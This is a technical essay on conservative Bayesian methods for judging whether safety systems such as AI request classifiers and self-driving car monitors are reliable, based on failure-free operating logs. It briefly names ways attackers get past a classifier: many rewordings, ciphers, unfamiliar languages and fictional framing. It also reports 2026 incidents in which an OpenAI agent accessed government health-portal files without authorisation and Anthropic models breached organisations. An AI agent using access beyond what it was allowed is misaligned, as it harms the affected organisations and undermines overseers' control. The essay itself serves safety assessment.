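For a bound of 0.001, an engineer who starts out 90% confident in the target and a sceptic who starts out 20% confident both end up above 95%, so they can accept the same conclusion despite their disagreement about the classifier. For a bound of 0.0002, the operational record barely matters, and the assessor needs to be 92% confident in an even stricter target before seeing the record. A safety case could report this smallest θ next to its conclusion. A regulator would then only have to judge whether the evidence for the design justifies at least that much confidence, which is easier than agreeing on an exact value.

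The target needs the same treatment. If the engineers can only defend a target of 0.0005, the smallest θ that supports the 0.001 bound rises from 17% to 61%. They may well be more confident in the easier target, so the change could help or hurt them overall. For future work, Salako and Muhammad suggest a more general approach in which the assessor gives a range for each probability in the partial prior instead of an exact number. With one target and a clean record, the worst case is the bottom of the range for θ.

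Another check is to convert the prior into an equivalent amount of data. If the target is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.001, a θ of 0.9 has the same effect as starting at even odds and then seeing 2,440 demands without a failure. For the car, the same θ is equivalent to about 204 million miles without a death, which would take Kalra and Paddock's fleet of a hundred cars more than nine years. Engineers may find it hard to say whether they are 90% confident, but easier to say whether their simulations and design reviews are as convincing as nine years of driving by that fleet without a death.

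The number of demands a prior is equivalent to depends on the claim as well as on the belief. For a bound of 0.0002, the same θ of 0.9 is equivalent to about 22,000 demands, so a prior that seems modest when it supports an easy claim can replace a very large test when it supports a strict one.

Statisticians make a similar conversion for complete priors from the beta family, treating each prior as a set of imaginary observations. The uniform prior is equivalent to one failure and one success, and the Jeffreys prior to half a failure and half a success. If none of five thousand real demands failed, the imaginary failures are the only ones in the calculation, and the expected pfd is 0.0002 under the uniform prior and 0.0001 under the Jeffreys prior. If a hundred of the five thousand demands had failed, the two answers would differ by less than half a percent.

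An assessor can also check whether the prior and the data conflict. O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data* adapts industry-wide figures for components in American nuclear plants, and repeats the compilers' warning to check that the prior is consistent with a plant's own data before combining the two. The simplest check is to calculate how probable the record was under the prior. The uniform prior treats every possible number of failures in 5,000 demands as equally likely, so it gives a clean record a probability of 1 in 5,001. The Jeffreys prior gives it a probability of about 1 in 125. Anyone who believed either prior should have been very surprised by the classifier's record. If they weren't, that suggests the prior never described their beliefs.

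This check is much worse at catching overconfidence, which is the more dangerous mistake in safety work. If the classifier meets its target of 0.0001, it has at least a 61% chance of handling 5,000 demands without a failure, so a clean record fits an optimistic prior well. But a classifier with a pfd of 0.0004 would also produce a clean record about one time in seven, so a clean record can't show that the prior was too optimistic.

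The check is more useful when there are failures. If the classifier meets its target, the chance of three or more failures in 5,000 demands is at most 1.4%. Suppose the engineers were 90% confident that it met the target and then saw three failures. Updating by Bayes' theorem would lower their confidence, but they would also have good reason to ask how they arrived at 90%.

### Does CBI only move the subjectivity?

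These calculations suggest an objection to the whole method. The assessor still chooses θ and ε, and those choices can decide the result, even though CBI was supposed to free the assessor from arbitrary priors. CBI's developers accept much of this. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had worked out how to support prior beliefs strong enough for the levels of safety people want from self-driving cars. Salako and Muhammad say that for extreme reliability requirements, the partial prior will have to "strongly influence the inference". Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, says that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it".

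They argue that the alternatives hide more of what the prior assumes. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0001, and a statistician completes the prior with a beta distribution that falls steadily from its peak at zero. Under the curve that matches the engineer's statement, the chance that the pfd exceeds 0.001 is about 1 in 10 billion. If the statistician instead picks a beta distribution that rises more steeply near zero, as the Jeffreys prior does, the chance is about 1 in 5 million. The engineer said nothing to justify either number, and a reviewer would struggle to explain why one curve is better than the other. CBI allows this chance to be as high as 10%, because the engineer's statement doesn't rule that out.

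A reviewer can question θ and ε directly. They can ask how many of the developer's earlier classifiers met a similar target, or put their own θ into the formula and see whether the conclusion still holds. A whole curve is much harder to question, because the reviewer has to work out which part of it affects the answer. For the 0.001 bound, that part is the far tail, where engineers have the least experience.

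I think this defence works against someone who prefers a conventional prior, but it doesn't show that θ is right. Few engineers could say whether they are 90% or 95% confident in a target, yet for the car that difference changes the required mileage by 69 million miles. CBI is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unstated, and takes their stated beliefs as given. If the developer chooses θ and also benefits from a favourable result, the regulator has reason to want a calculation that doesn't use θ.

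The classical method gives a guarantee that does not depend on prior beliefs. A car that is more dangerous than human drivers has at most a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. This is true whether or not the manufacturer exaggerates, so a regulator can hold honest and exaggerating manufacturers to the same standard. But the method gives no credit for good design, so a simple shutdown system that experts have verified line by line has to pass the same test as one that nobody understands.

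The classical method also leaves out how common unsafe systems are, which matters when assessing a new one. In Strigini's example, most large airliner types have had low accident rates, but when a new type comes up for certification, the regulator has to decide whether it is one of the rare types that will kill many passengers before engineers fix its design. The answer depends partly on how common such types are.

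The classical method also requires judgement. Someone has to choose the confidence level, and Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At 50%, the required mileage falls from 275 million to 64 million, which is less than CBI requires for 95% confidence from a manufacturer with a θ of 0.9. At 99%, it rises to 422 million. Someone also has to choose the human benchmark, and leaving out motorcycle deaths would lower it and increase the required mileage. But unlike θ, which is a belief about one particular car, these choices set the standard a car has to meet, so a regulator can fix them in advance for every manufacturer.

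In the same mailing-list discussion, Derek Jones, who works on evidence-based software engineering, objected to RAND's assumption of a hundred test cars. He proposed 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, which would cover 275 million miles in about five months. Strigini replied that RAND was asking whether to allow mass operation at all. A regulator can't require evidence from 100,000 cars on public roads before deciding whether it is safe to put them there. He considers the Bayesian approach more realistic, because nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that give some confidence before it is driven.

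An assessor can report both the CBI and the classical calculations. For the safeguard with a target of 0.0001 and a bound of 0.001, CBI requires 830 failure-free demands at a θ of 0.9, and the classical method requires 2,995. The developer then has to explain what evidence justifies running 2,165 fewer tests.

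## Operational logs: what a record without failures shows

The classifier's record of five thousand requests without a failure raises the odds that its probability of failure is at most 0.001 by a factor of 90. This holds only if all five thousand requests were dangerous, the classifier blocked every one, and future requests resemble them. A log alone doesn't establish any of this. An assessor also needs a definition of a demand, a count of the demands, a judgement of each outcome, and an operational profile that stays stable between the period of the log and the period the claim covers.

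### From a log to a count of demands

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) works through these steps for a runtime monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor checks each manoeuvre the main driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes, for instance by braking. Each decision is one demand, however many camera frames went into it. Safe proposals count as demands too, because the monitor can fail by braking for no reason.

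Engineers record the input, the decision, the software version and the driving conditions. They then keep only the decisions made by one version in one set of conditions, such as version 5.2 at city junctions with traffic lights, in dry daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second.

When the monitor allows a manoeuvre, engineers can judge the decision by looking at what happened next. Decisions to brake are harder to judge, because a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done, and that reconstruction depends on a model. In Salako and Muhammad's example, engineers judge 50,000 decisions and find two needless interventions and two missed hazards. The analysis assumes these judgements are correct.

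A request classifier presents the opposite difficulty. A reviewer can read a blocked request and decide whether it was dangerous, but a dangerous request that gets through is mixed in with millions of harmless ones that nobody reads. An assessor who treats the blocked requests as the full list of demands will therefore always find a perfect record, because each miss is left out of both the demand count and the failure count.

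Reading a random sample of the allowed requests gives only weak evidence of how many dangerous ones the classifier missed, unless the sample is very large. Suppose the classifier blocked 5,000 dangerous requests and allowed 10 million others, and reviewers read 10,000 of the allowed requests, chosen at random, and find nothing dangerous. The classical calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 10,000 allowed requests are dangerous, but at that limit the classifier would have missed about 3,000, or 37% of all the dangerous requests. If it had missed only five, or about 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, reviewers would have to read about 4.5 million allowed requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

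A slower, more thorough second classifier could search the whole log and pass suspicious requests to the reviewers. This would take the reviewers much less time, but the count would then depend on what the second classifier misses.

Even a perfect count covers only one version of the classifier and the people who used it that year. Claims about a new version, or about attackers who choose their requests to get past the classifier, need separate arguments.

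### Failures that nobody notices

Suppose the count of demands is right, but reviewers notice each failure only with probability d. A demand then produces a recorded failure with probability d × pfd, and the likelihood of a log with no recorded failures is

(1 − d × pfd)ⁿ

A log with no recorded failures bounds only the product of the classifier's probability of failure on demand (pfd) and d, the probability that reviewers notice a failure. Whatever the log's length, a classifier with a pfd of 0.0001 and reviewers who notice every failure is exactly as likely to produce such a log as one with a pfd of 0.001 and reviewers who notice a tenth of its failures.

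The table applies this to the classifier's five thousand requests. The last two columns use a target of 0.0001 and a required bound of 0.001.

| Share of failures noticed (d) | Classical 95% bound on the pfd | Smallest θ that gives 95% | Demands needed if θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 17% | 830 |
| 0.5 | 0.0012 | 67% | 1,660 |
| 0.1 | 0.0060 | 92% | 8,300 |

If reviewers notice one failure in ten, the assessor has to be 92% confident that the target is met before seeing the log, compared with 17% if reviewers notice every failure. Poor monitoring therefore makes the conclusion depend more on the prior, even though the log looks the same.

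An assessor rarely knows d exactly. If the assessor can defend only a minimum value, the worst case pairs a good classifier with perfect reviewers and a bad classifier with the poorest reviewers that the minimum allows. This is plausible, since a classifier and its reviewers may both be weak in the same language. With a minimum of 0.5, five thousand clean requests multiply the odds by 7.4, compared with 9.5 if d were known to be 0.5. With a minimum of 0.1, they leave the odds unchanged.

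Below 0.1, a clean log lowers the worst-case confidence. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that the classifier is good but can't rule out that reviewers would miss every failure of a bad one, the worst-case confidence falls to 84.5%. It falls because a good classifier had some chance of a recorded failure, while a bad one whose failures were all missed had none.

A developer can estimate d by planting known failures among the material that reviewers check and counting how many they find. The estimate will be too high if the planted failures are easier to spot than real ones.

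The value of d may also change over time. During road tests of self-driving cars, a safety driver takes over when something goes wrong, and companies report these takeovers as "disengagements". Zhao and colleagues warn against reading the falling rate of disengagements as a measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly, and sometimes neither the driver nor the car notices a dangerous situation that happens to end well. As the car improves, its driver may trust it more and watch it less closely. Disengagements would then fall partly because the car makes fewer mistakes and partly because drivers catch a smaller share of them.

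Some failures are discovered only after a long delay. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of runs, and notified the government on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April.

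These incidents involved AI agents and weren't tests of a request filter, and without a count of demands they can't provide a pfd. They do show that a log can show no failures for weeks after one has happened. A log of OpenAI's agents closed at the end of July would have left out the Medicare breach. One precaution is to exclude recent demands until reviewers have had time to catch up, though this doesn't help with failures that nobody ever finds. With a delay of 54 days, the time from 19 June to 12 August, five thousand requests spread evenly over a year would shrink to about 4,260.

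### What one failure costs

If reviewers find failures, the likelihood for k failures in n demands becomes xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which peaks at x = k/n and falls on both sides. A very small pfd then makes the record improbable, because an almost perfect safeguard would hardly ever have failed.

The floor p_l is the smallest pfd that the assessor considers possible. In the worst case, the belief θ sits at whichever end of its range, p_l or the target ε, makes the record less probable. That end is always ε for a record without failures, but it is p_l after one failure in a fairly short record.

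The table shows how many demands the safeguard needs in total for 95% confidence in a bound of 0.001 if exactly one demand ends in failure, given a target of 0.0001 and a θ of 0.9. With no failures, it needs 830 demands, whatever the floor.

| Floor | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5,400 |
| 0.000001 | 7,660 |
| 0.00000001 | 12,250 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

Allowing for a better safeguard increases the testing needed because an assessor who is 90% confident in the target could believe that the safeguard is either almost flawless or bad. A single failure is strong evidence against "almost flawless", which leaves "bad". If the floor is zero, the whole 90% may have been belief in a safeguard that never fails. One failure then reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no later success can raise it.

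Zhao and colleagues set the floor for self-driving cars at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect. A classifier has no obvious equivalent to these mechanical failures. Salako and Muhammad suggest looking at the errors of comparable systems, and cite a study of 16 leading pedestrian detectors, all of which made mistakes across six datasets. Evidence like this makes a floor of zero hard to defend, but it is hard to use it to choose between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸, and that choice changes the requirement by about 4,600 demands.

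The assessor can do without a floor above zero by describing their belief in more detail. Suppose they place 50 of their 90 percentage points between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and have no view about how the other 40 are spread below that. They now need about 6,000 demands after one failure, even with a floor of zero. The failure does not rule out the 50 points, because a safeguard in that range is good but fails occasionally.

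Zhao and colleagues consider a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile for the self-driving car when one death has occurred. With a θ of 0.9, CBI requires 3.88 billion miles, compared with the 243 million they give for the classical method. Without a death, CBI would require about 186 million, so the death multiplies the requirement by 21. Much of that increase comes from the floor. Raising the floor from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would cut the requirement to 2.2 billion miles.

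The gap between CBI and the classical method is smaller than it looks, because the classical figure of 243 million miles appears to be for a weaker claim. A car with a death rate exactly at the bound would have a 74% chance of driving that far with no more than one death, so passing such a test can't give 95% confidence in the bound. The figure fits an approximate test of whether the car's death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. An exact classical calculation for the bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ requires about 1.15 billion miles, so CBI requires 3.4 times as many miles as the classical method, not 16 times.

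Further deaths also increase the mileage required. In a second example, with 43 deaths and a bound of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹, CBI requires 78.9 billion miles, and each death adds about 1.8 billion.

Zhao and colleagues also ask how much further a car must drive without another death to restore a claim after the first. They imagine a company that finds no design fault, attributes the death to bad luck and keeps using the same car. The extra mileage needed depends on how far the car had driven before the death, and tends to 1/ε as that distance grows. This limit is about 9.2 billion miles for the car and 10,000 demands for a safeguard with a target of 0.0001.

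The limit doesn't depend on θ or on the required confidence. A very long clean record supports a bound that exceeds the target by only a small gap, g. One failure multiplies the odds on the claim by the ratio of the target to the bound, which is roughly 1 − g/ε. Each later success multiplies them by roughly 1 + g, so it takes about 1/ε successes to cancel one failure, whatever the value of g.

After a failure, a shorter record can need more additional clean demands than this. With a floor of 10⁻⁶ and a θ of 0.9, about 7,470 clean demands give 95% confidence in a bound of 0.0002. If the next demand ends in failure, it takes about 22,900 more clean demands to regain that confidence.

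### When the log omits the kind of failure

The runtime monitor can fail by braking needlessly (a false positive) or by missing a hazard (a false negative). Many logs record that a failure occurred but not which kind. Salako and Muhammad examine what an assessor loses by using such a log.

They assume that the assessor has some confidence in a target for the total probability of failure, with both kinds added together. Their four theorems cover the combinations of two conditions: whether the log gives the kind of each failure, and whether the assessor can defend a floor for each kind or only for the total. The worst-case prior follows the same rule as for a single kind of failure, applied to two unknown probabilities.

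In the paper's first scenario, the monitor has a target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, the assessor is 90% confident that it meets this target, and no failures occur. All four theorems then require the same number of decisions for 95% confidence in a given bound, because there are no failures to classify.

In the second scenario, the monitor fails once after the assessor's worst-case confidence has reached 95%. The table shows how that confidence changes if the monitor never fails again.

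| | Floor only for the total | Floor for each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Log omits the kind | Returns to 95% | Returns to 95% |
| Log gives the kind | Stays at zero | Returns to 95%, but can take far longer |

Suppose the failure was needless braking. An assessor with a floor only for the total has not ruled out a monitor that meets the target and never brakes needlessly. In the worst case, all of their 90% belief is in such a monitor, so the failure reduces that belief to zero, just as any failure does when the floor is zero.

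A separate floor for each kind of failure prevents this, but recovery is still slow. If the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions before failing, it needs about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor would calculate without knowing the kind of failure. The gap is this large because a record that long supports a bound less than 1% above the target. The gap is smaller for the safeguard that failed after 7,470 clean demands. If the assessor divides the safeguard's floor of 10⁻⁶ equally between two kinds of failure, the safeguard needs about 60,000 further demands, compared with 22,900 when the kind is unknown.

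An assessor who doesn't know the kind of failure is therefore more confident than one who does, even though both use CBI. CBI is conservative relative to the record, and these two assessors have different records. The likelihood of "one failure of some kind" is the sum of the likelihoods of the two possibilities, so the resulting confidence is a weighted average of the confidence under each and can't be lower than the lower of the two.

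Salako and Muhammad address this by repeating the calculation for every possible combination of kinds and reporting the lowest result. Two unidentified failures, for example, could both be false positives, both be false negatives, or be one of each. If the assessor has no floor for each kind, the lowest result is zero.

The same mathematics applies to a request classifier that misses two kinds of dangerous request, such as those in an unfamiliar language and those disguised as fiction, but somebody has to choose the categories. If an assessor divides failures finely enough, each one is the first of its kind, and each kind needs a defensible floor. A developer who uses one broad category will get a more favourable result from the same failures, so the safety case should explain the choice of categories.

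### When one demand affects the next

All these calculations assume that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao drop this assumption in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They use a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz with a second unknown, λ, which is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals the pfd, demands are independent. If it is larger, failures come in clusters and so do successes. The likelihood of n successes becomes

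(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

At the extreme, where λ is 1, this is 1 − x, because every later demand has the same outcome as the first. A bad system can then easily produce a clean record of any length. Salako and Zhao suggest realistic examples, such as tests that are all unusually easy or an oracle that doesn't detect failures.

The assessor states how likely outcomes are to be positively correlated and how likely they are to be negatively correlated, and CBI finds the worst prior consistent with those probabilities. Salako and Zhao tried three complete priors for the pfd, each with a mean of 0.0001, and gave each kind of correlation a probability of 5%. At first, confidence in a bound of 0.0001 stayed close to the result for independent demands. It then grew more slowly, reached a peak and fell towards zero, even though the system never failed. Salako and Zhao prove that this eventually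 happens whenever the assessor gives positive correlation any probability above zero. Doubts about negative correlation made no noticeable difference.

The table applies the Klotz model to a safeguard with a target of 0.0001, a θ of 0.9 and a required bound of 0.001. The last two columns give the worst-case confidence when the assessor's doubt (the probability they give to positive correlation) is 1% or 5%.

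| Demands without a failure | Independent | 1% doubt | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% | 92.3% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% | 91.6% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 92.4% | 70.9% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 37.8% | 10.8% |

With a 1% doubt, confidence peaks at about 98% after some 4,400 demands, so no clean record can raise it to 99%. With a 5% doubt, it never reaches 95%. In the worst case, the safeguard either has a pfd of 0.0001 and independent demands, or has a pfd above the bound but keeps succeeding because its successes cluster. The first has less than a 1% chance of handling 50,000 demands without a failure, while the second is almost certain to do so.

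Few assessors would lose confidence in a safeguard because it kept working. They would probably say that it might have no relevant faults at all, and this changes the result. If the assessor with a 1% doubt also gives a 50% probability to a pfd of zero, their confidence settles at about 98% as the record grows. The log looks reassuring again only because the assessor already believed, before reading it, that the safeguard might have no relevant faults.

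Salako and Zhao's follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, covers records that contain failures. In some scenarios, an assessor who has seen a few failures can be more confident than one who has seen none. This makes sense if the failures are isolated, because they are evidence that the tests could catch failures and that the system recovers afterwards. Clustered failures lower the assessor's confidence. The paper gives several reasons why failures cluster, including that inputs that cause failures often lie close together and that a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state.

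When one user rewords a dangerous request fifty times, the inputs are very similar. The classifier will probably block all fifty versions if it recognises the topic, but several may get through if it doesn't. Suppose the classifier's five thousand requests came from a hundred users who each tried fifty wordings.

In the Klotz model, failures come in runs averaging fifty requests when λ is 0.98. Five thousand clean requests then provide about as much evidence as a hundred independent ones. They multiply the odds that the failure rate is within a bound of 0.001 by 1.09, compared with 90 if every request were independent. The correct multiplier lies between these two and depends on how well the classifier's response to one wording predicts its response to the next.

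An assessor who can't estimate this dependence can instead treat each user's whole series of attempts as one demand. The classifier then fails on a demand if any of the fifty wordings gets through. Independence between demands is easier to defend, but the log now contains only a hundred of them. With no failures, the classical method gives 95% confidence that the classifier fails for no more than 3% of such users. The number of independent demands may be even lower than a hundred, because one person can open several accounts.

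## Records from earlier versions, other settings and staged releases

The classifier took a year to receive its five thousand dangerous requests. Its developer may well retrain it several times in a year, and each retraining produces a new classifier with no record of its own. If only the current version's record counted, the developer would never have much evidence.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) point out in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the international standard IEC 61508 accepts a history of successful use only from an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this wasteful. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to work out how much weight to give it.

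### Two versions, one record

Zhao and colleagues extended CBI to two unknown pfds, X for version A, which has a record, and Y for its replacement, version B. The assessor still has confidence θ that A meets the target ε. They add one belief about the change:

P(Y ≤ X) = φ

So φ is the assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A. Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on historical evidence about similar systems, such as how often comparable changes have made them less reliable. The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a new setting, as when a self-driving car starts operating in another city.

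If neither version has failed, the worst-case prior for the claim that B's pfd is at most p contains three possibilities:

- Both versions have a pfd of ε, with probability θ + φ − 1.
- Both versions have a pfd just above p, with probability 1 − θ.
- A has the smallest possible pfd, p_l, and B has a pfd just above p, with probability 1 − φ.

B is good enough only if both versions have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of ε. With θ at 0.9 and φ at 0.95, there is a 10% chance that A misses its target and a 5% chance that B is worse than A. In the worst case these never happen together, so the chance that both versions are good is 85%.

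If φ is 1 − θ or less, the assessor's belief that B is no worse than A could apply entirely to cases where A is bad. The worst-case confidence in B is then zero, however long the two records are.

After *a* clean demands on A and *b* on B, the worst-case confidence in B is

(θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵃ⁺ᵇ / [(θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵃ⁺ᵇ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵇ + (1 − φ)(1 − p_l)ᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car whose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence when θ is 0.9. If φ is 1, the two versions' records add together, so version B needs no miles of its own. If φ is 0.99, B needs about 19 million. If φ is 0.8, they report around 170 million, though their formula gives closer to 177 million.

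The last result looks paradoxical because B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, even though B is probably no worse than A and A's record counts as evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor was 90% confident that A met its target but never expressed that much confidence in B. With φ at 0.8, the stated beliefs guarantee only a 70% chance that B is good enough. Starting from 70% without A's record, B would need about 194 million miles, and A's 69 million miles reduce that by only 17 million. With φ at 0.99, B would need 79 million miles without A's record, and the record reduces that by 60 million.

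An assessor might prefer to ignore A and assess B from scratch. Zhao and colleagues think it may be unwise to discard knowledge, but suggest comparing the results with and without it. Assessing B alone takes less work only if the assessor can defend a high θ for B itself.

### When a longer record for A weakens the case for B

The table shows the three probabilities for the classifier before B has received any requests. The target is 0.0001, the required bound is 0.001, θ is 0.9, φ is 0.95 and the floor is zero. The last column shows how many clean requests B would need for 95% confidence.

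| Clean requests on A | Both at 0.0001 | Both just above 0.001 | A flawless, B just above 0.001 | Clean requests B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1,340 |
| 1,000 | 89.9% | 4.3% | 5.8% | 850 |
| 5,000 | 91.1% | 0.1% | 8.8% | 690 |
| 20,000 | 69.7% | under 0.1% | 30.3% | 2,340 |
| 50,000 | 10.3% | under 0.1% | 89.7% | 5,680 |

Over the first five thousand requests, A's failure-free record helps B, mainly by ruling out almost all of the possibility that both versions are bad. After that, the record mostly distinguishes between an A with a pfd of 0.0001 and an A that never fails. An A with a pfd of 0.0001 has less than a 1% chance of handling 50,000 requests without a failure, so a record that long favours a flawless A. But in the worst-case prior, a flawless A always comes with a bad B, so the longer record lowers confidence in B.

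With φ at 0.95, confidence in B peaks at about 92% after some 2,900 requests on A, so A's record alone can never give 95% confidence in B. It can if φ is 0.99 and A has handled between about 1,150 and 15,400 requests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes a similar decline in confidence for a single system whose successes may be correlated.

Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to the belief that B must be bad because A is superb, and they agree that experience would not normally support it. However, nothing the assessor has said rules it out. When the worst-case prior is absurd, they recommend looking for relevant beliefs the assessor left out, or for mistakes in how the assessor turned the evidence into probabilities. They also warn that the absurd prior may be the limit of plausible ones, in which case the assessor can't reject it just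 because the answer is unwelcome.

### What kind of improvement?

The decline would not occur if the assessor believed that B has the same chance φ of being no worse than A, however good A turns out to be. A's record then can't change the assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A, and confidence in B is at least φ times confidence in A. For the classifier with φ at 0.95, confidence in B is at least 94.9% after five thousand clean requests on A, and this lower bound approaches 95% as A's record grows. Salako and colleagues solve the problem for a weaker version of this belief, which divides A's possible pfds into three ranges. Under that version, a long enough record for A still eventually lowers confidence in B.

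Whether an assessor can defend the stronger belief depends on what changed. If B adds a second, independent filter to A, and that filter can only block more requests, every request that gets past B would also have got past A. B is then no worse than A, whatever A's pfd is, except in rare cases where the added filter itself causes failures. Retraining doesn't guarantee this. The better A is, the harder it is for a retrained classifier to match it, so a φ of 0.95 could be reasonable for a mediocre A but far too high for a nearly perfect one.

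The way a test is constructed can also provide evidence for a change of setting. Salako and colleagues describe a stress test that contains the same types of demand as real use but a higher proportion of difficult ones. Suppose a classifier misses 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests in English and 1 in 100 in Welsh. If 20% of the test requests are in Welsh, compared with 2% in real use, its pfd is about 0.0021 in the test and 0.0003 in use. An assessor can claim that the pfd is no higher in use than in the test without knowing either miss rate, provided the classifier is weaker in Welsh and the test requests in each language resemble real ones.

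Small differences in wording can change the result considerably. In one comparison by Salako and colleagues, the assessor is 95% confident that A meets the required bound *and* that B is no worse than A. This belief already implies 95% confidence that B meets the bound, before either version has handled any demands. Being 95% confident only that B is no worse than A sounds similar, but it gives no information about whether either version meets the bound. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to pick whichever wording gives the best answer.

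A separate belief that B meets its target also reduces the miles B needs. They consider a car with a target of 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile and a required bound of 10⁻⁸, for which a single version needs 75.5 million miles when θ is 0.9. If A has driven that far and φ is 0.95, their formulas give 79 million miles for B when the assessor has a belief only about A's target, and 51 million when the assessor is also 90% confident that B meets its own. In the first case, A's record and the claim of improvement together help slightly less than 90% confidence in B would on its own.

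### Repairing a system and testing it again

New versions often follow a failure. A common rule is to treat the repaired system as new and make it pass the same test again. Littlewood and Wright showed that this rule can be too lenient, even though it gives the developer no credit for any successes before the failure.

Their test for a pfd below 0.001 required 4,602 demands without a failure. Suppose the system fails on demand 1,000 and engineers remove the fault. With one failure on record, the test requires 6,635 demands in total, so the repaired system should handle another 5,635 without failing. Restarting the count after the repair would require only 4,602. If the failure comes on the first demand, the repaired system should handle another 6,634 when the count continues. Restarting is stricter only if the failure comes after demand 2,033.

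Repeated attempts increase the chance that a system passes without having improved. A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of exactly 0.001 has about a 1% chance of passing the original test. If the developer makes a useless repair after each failure and starts the test again, the system has a 63% chance of passing at least once in a hundred attempts.

Littlewood and Wright prefer to set the requirement as a prediction, such as a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. Meeting this requirement also takes 4,602 demands without a failure, but one failure raises the total to 9,229. Even if the system fails on the last demand of the first test, it then needs another 4,627 demands without a failure, so a failure always makes the next test longer than the original.

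These calculations assume that the repair leaves the pfd unchanged. Littlewood and Wright defend giving no credit for the repair, because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the pfd. They admit that their model isn't conservative about bad repairs, since a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one.

Starting again can be even more lenient under CBI, because it also restores the prior. Suppose the classifier has a target of 0.0001, a floor of 0.00001 and a θ of 0.9, and an attacker gets through on the 500th dangerous request. If the patch makes no difference, the classifier needs about 4,900 further clean requests for 95% confidence in a bound of 0.001. If the developer treats the patched classifier as a new system and resets θ to 0.9, it needs only 830. But the same team built both versions, and the first one's failure is some evidence against that 90% confidence.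 Salako and colleagues warn that assessing a repaired system from scratch can be over-optimistic if the fault undermines the assumptions behind the assessment.

The patch's effect depends on the attack. If the attacker wrote the request in a simple cipher, the developer can check that this cipher no longer works, but other ciphers may still work. Retraining the classifier on encoded text could also make it worse at recognising ordinary requests. After the patch, attackers will try other methods, so the operational profile changes along with the classifier. An assessor reusing the old record therefore needs to justify a φ that covers both the patch and the new mix of requests.

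### Staged release

Developers often release a system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out how quickly developers can expand. The paper's measure of confidence is the probability that the system will complete a stated amount of future operation without a mishap, meaning an accident or other harmful failure.

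The 2022 paper builds on a 2013 result by Strigini and Povyakalo, in which the assessor states only α, the probability that the system has no relevant faults. The worst-case probability of no mishap depends only on α and the ratio of future to past operation. Once the operator sets the minimum acceptable value for this probability, the method gives how much future operation the record supports, which the paper calls the confidence horizon. If the horizon is k times the past operation, each further month without a mishap extends it by k months for a fleet of constant size.

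A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner than one of constant size. If a manufacturer adds the same number of vehicles every month, the fleet's total mileage grows with the square of time. The fleet therefore reaches k + 1 times its past mileage when it has been running √(k + 1) times as long, so the horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the period already elapsed. This holds for any constant rate of production.

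The table gives the α that a 95% chance of no mishap requires.

| Future operation, as a multiple of the past (k) | α needed for 95% | Future time with a steadily growing fleet, as a multiple of the past |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 2.32 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 9.05 |

When k is 100, the record adds almost nothing to the assessor's prior confidence, but it adds more over shorter periods. An assessor who starts with 82% confidence can reach 95% for as much future operation as they have already seen.

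One of the paper's examples is a simple self-driving vehicle for a protected site such as a mine. The assessor sets α at 0.92, so k is 5. Five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, for a total of 120 vehicle-months. This gives a horizon of 600 more vehicle-months, which five vehicles would take ten years to cover.

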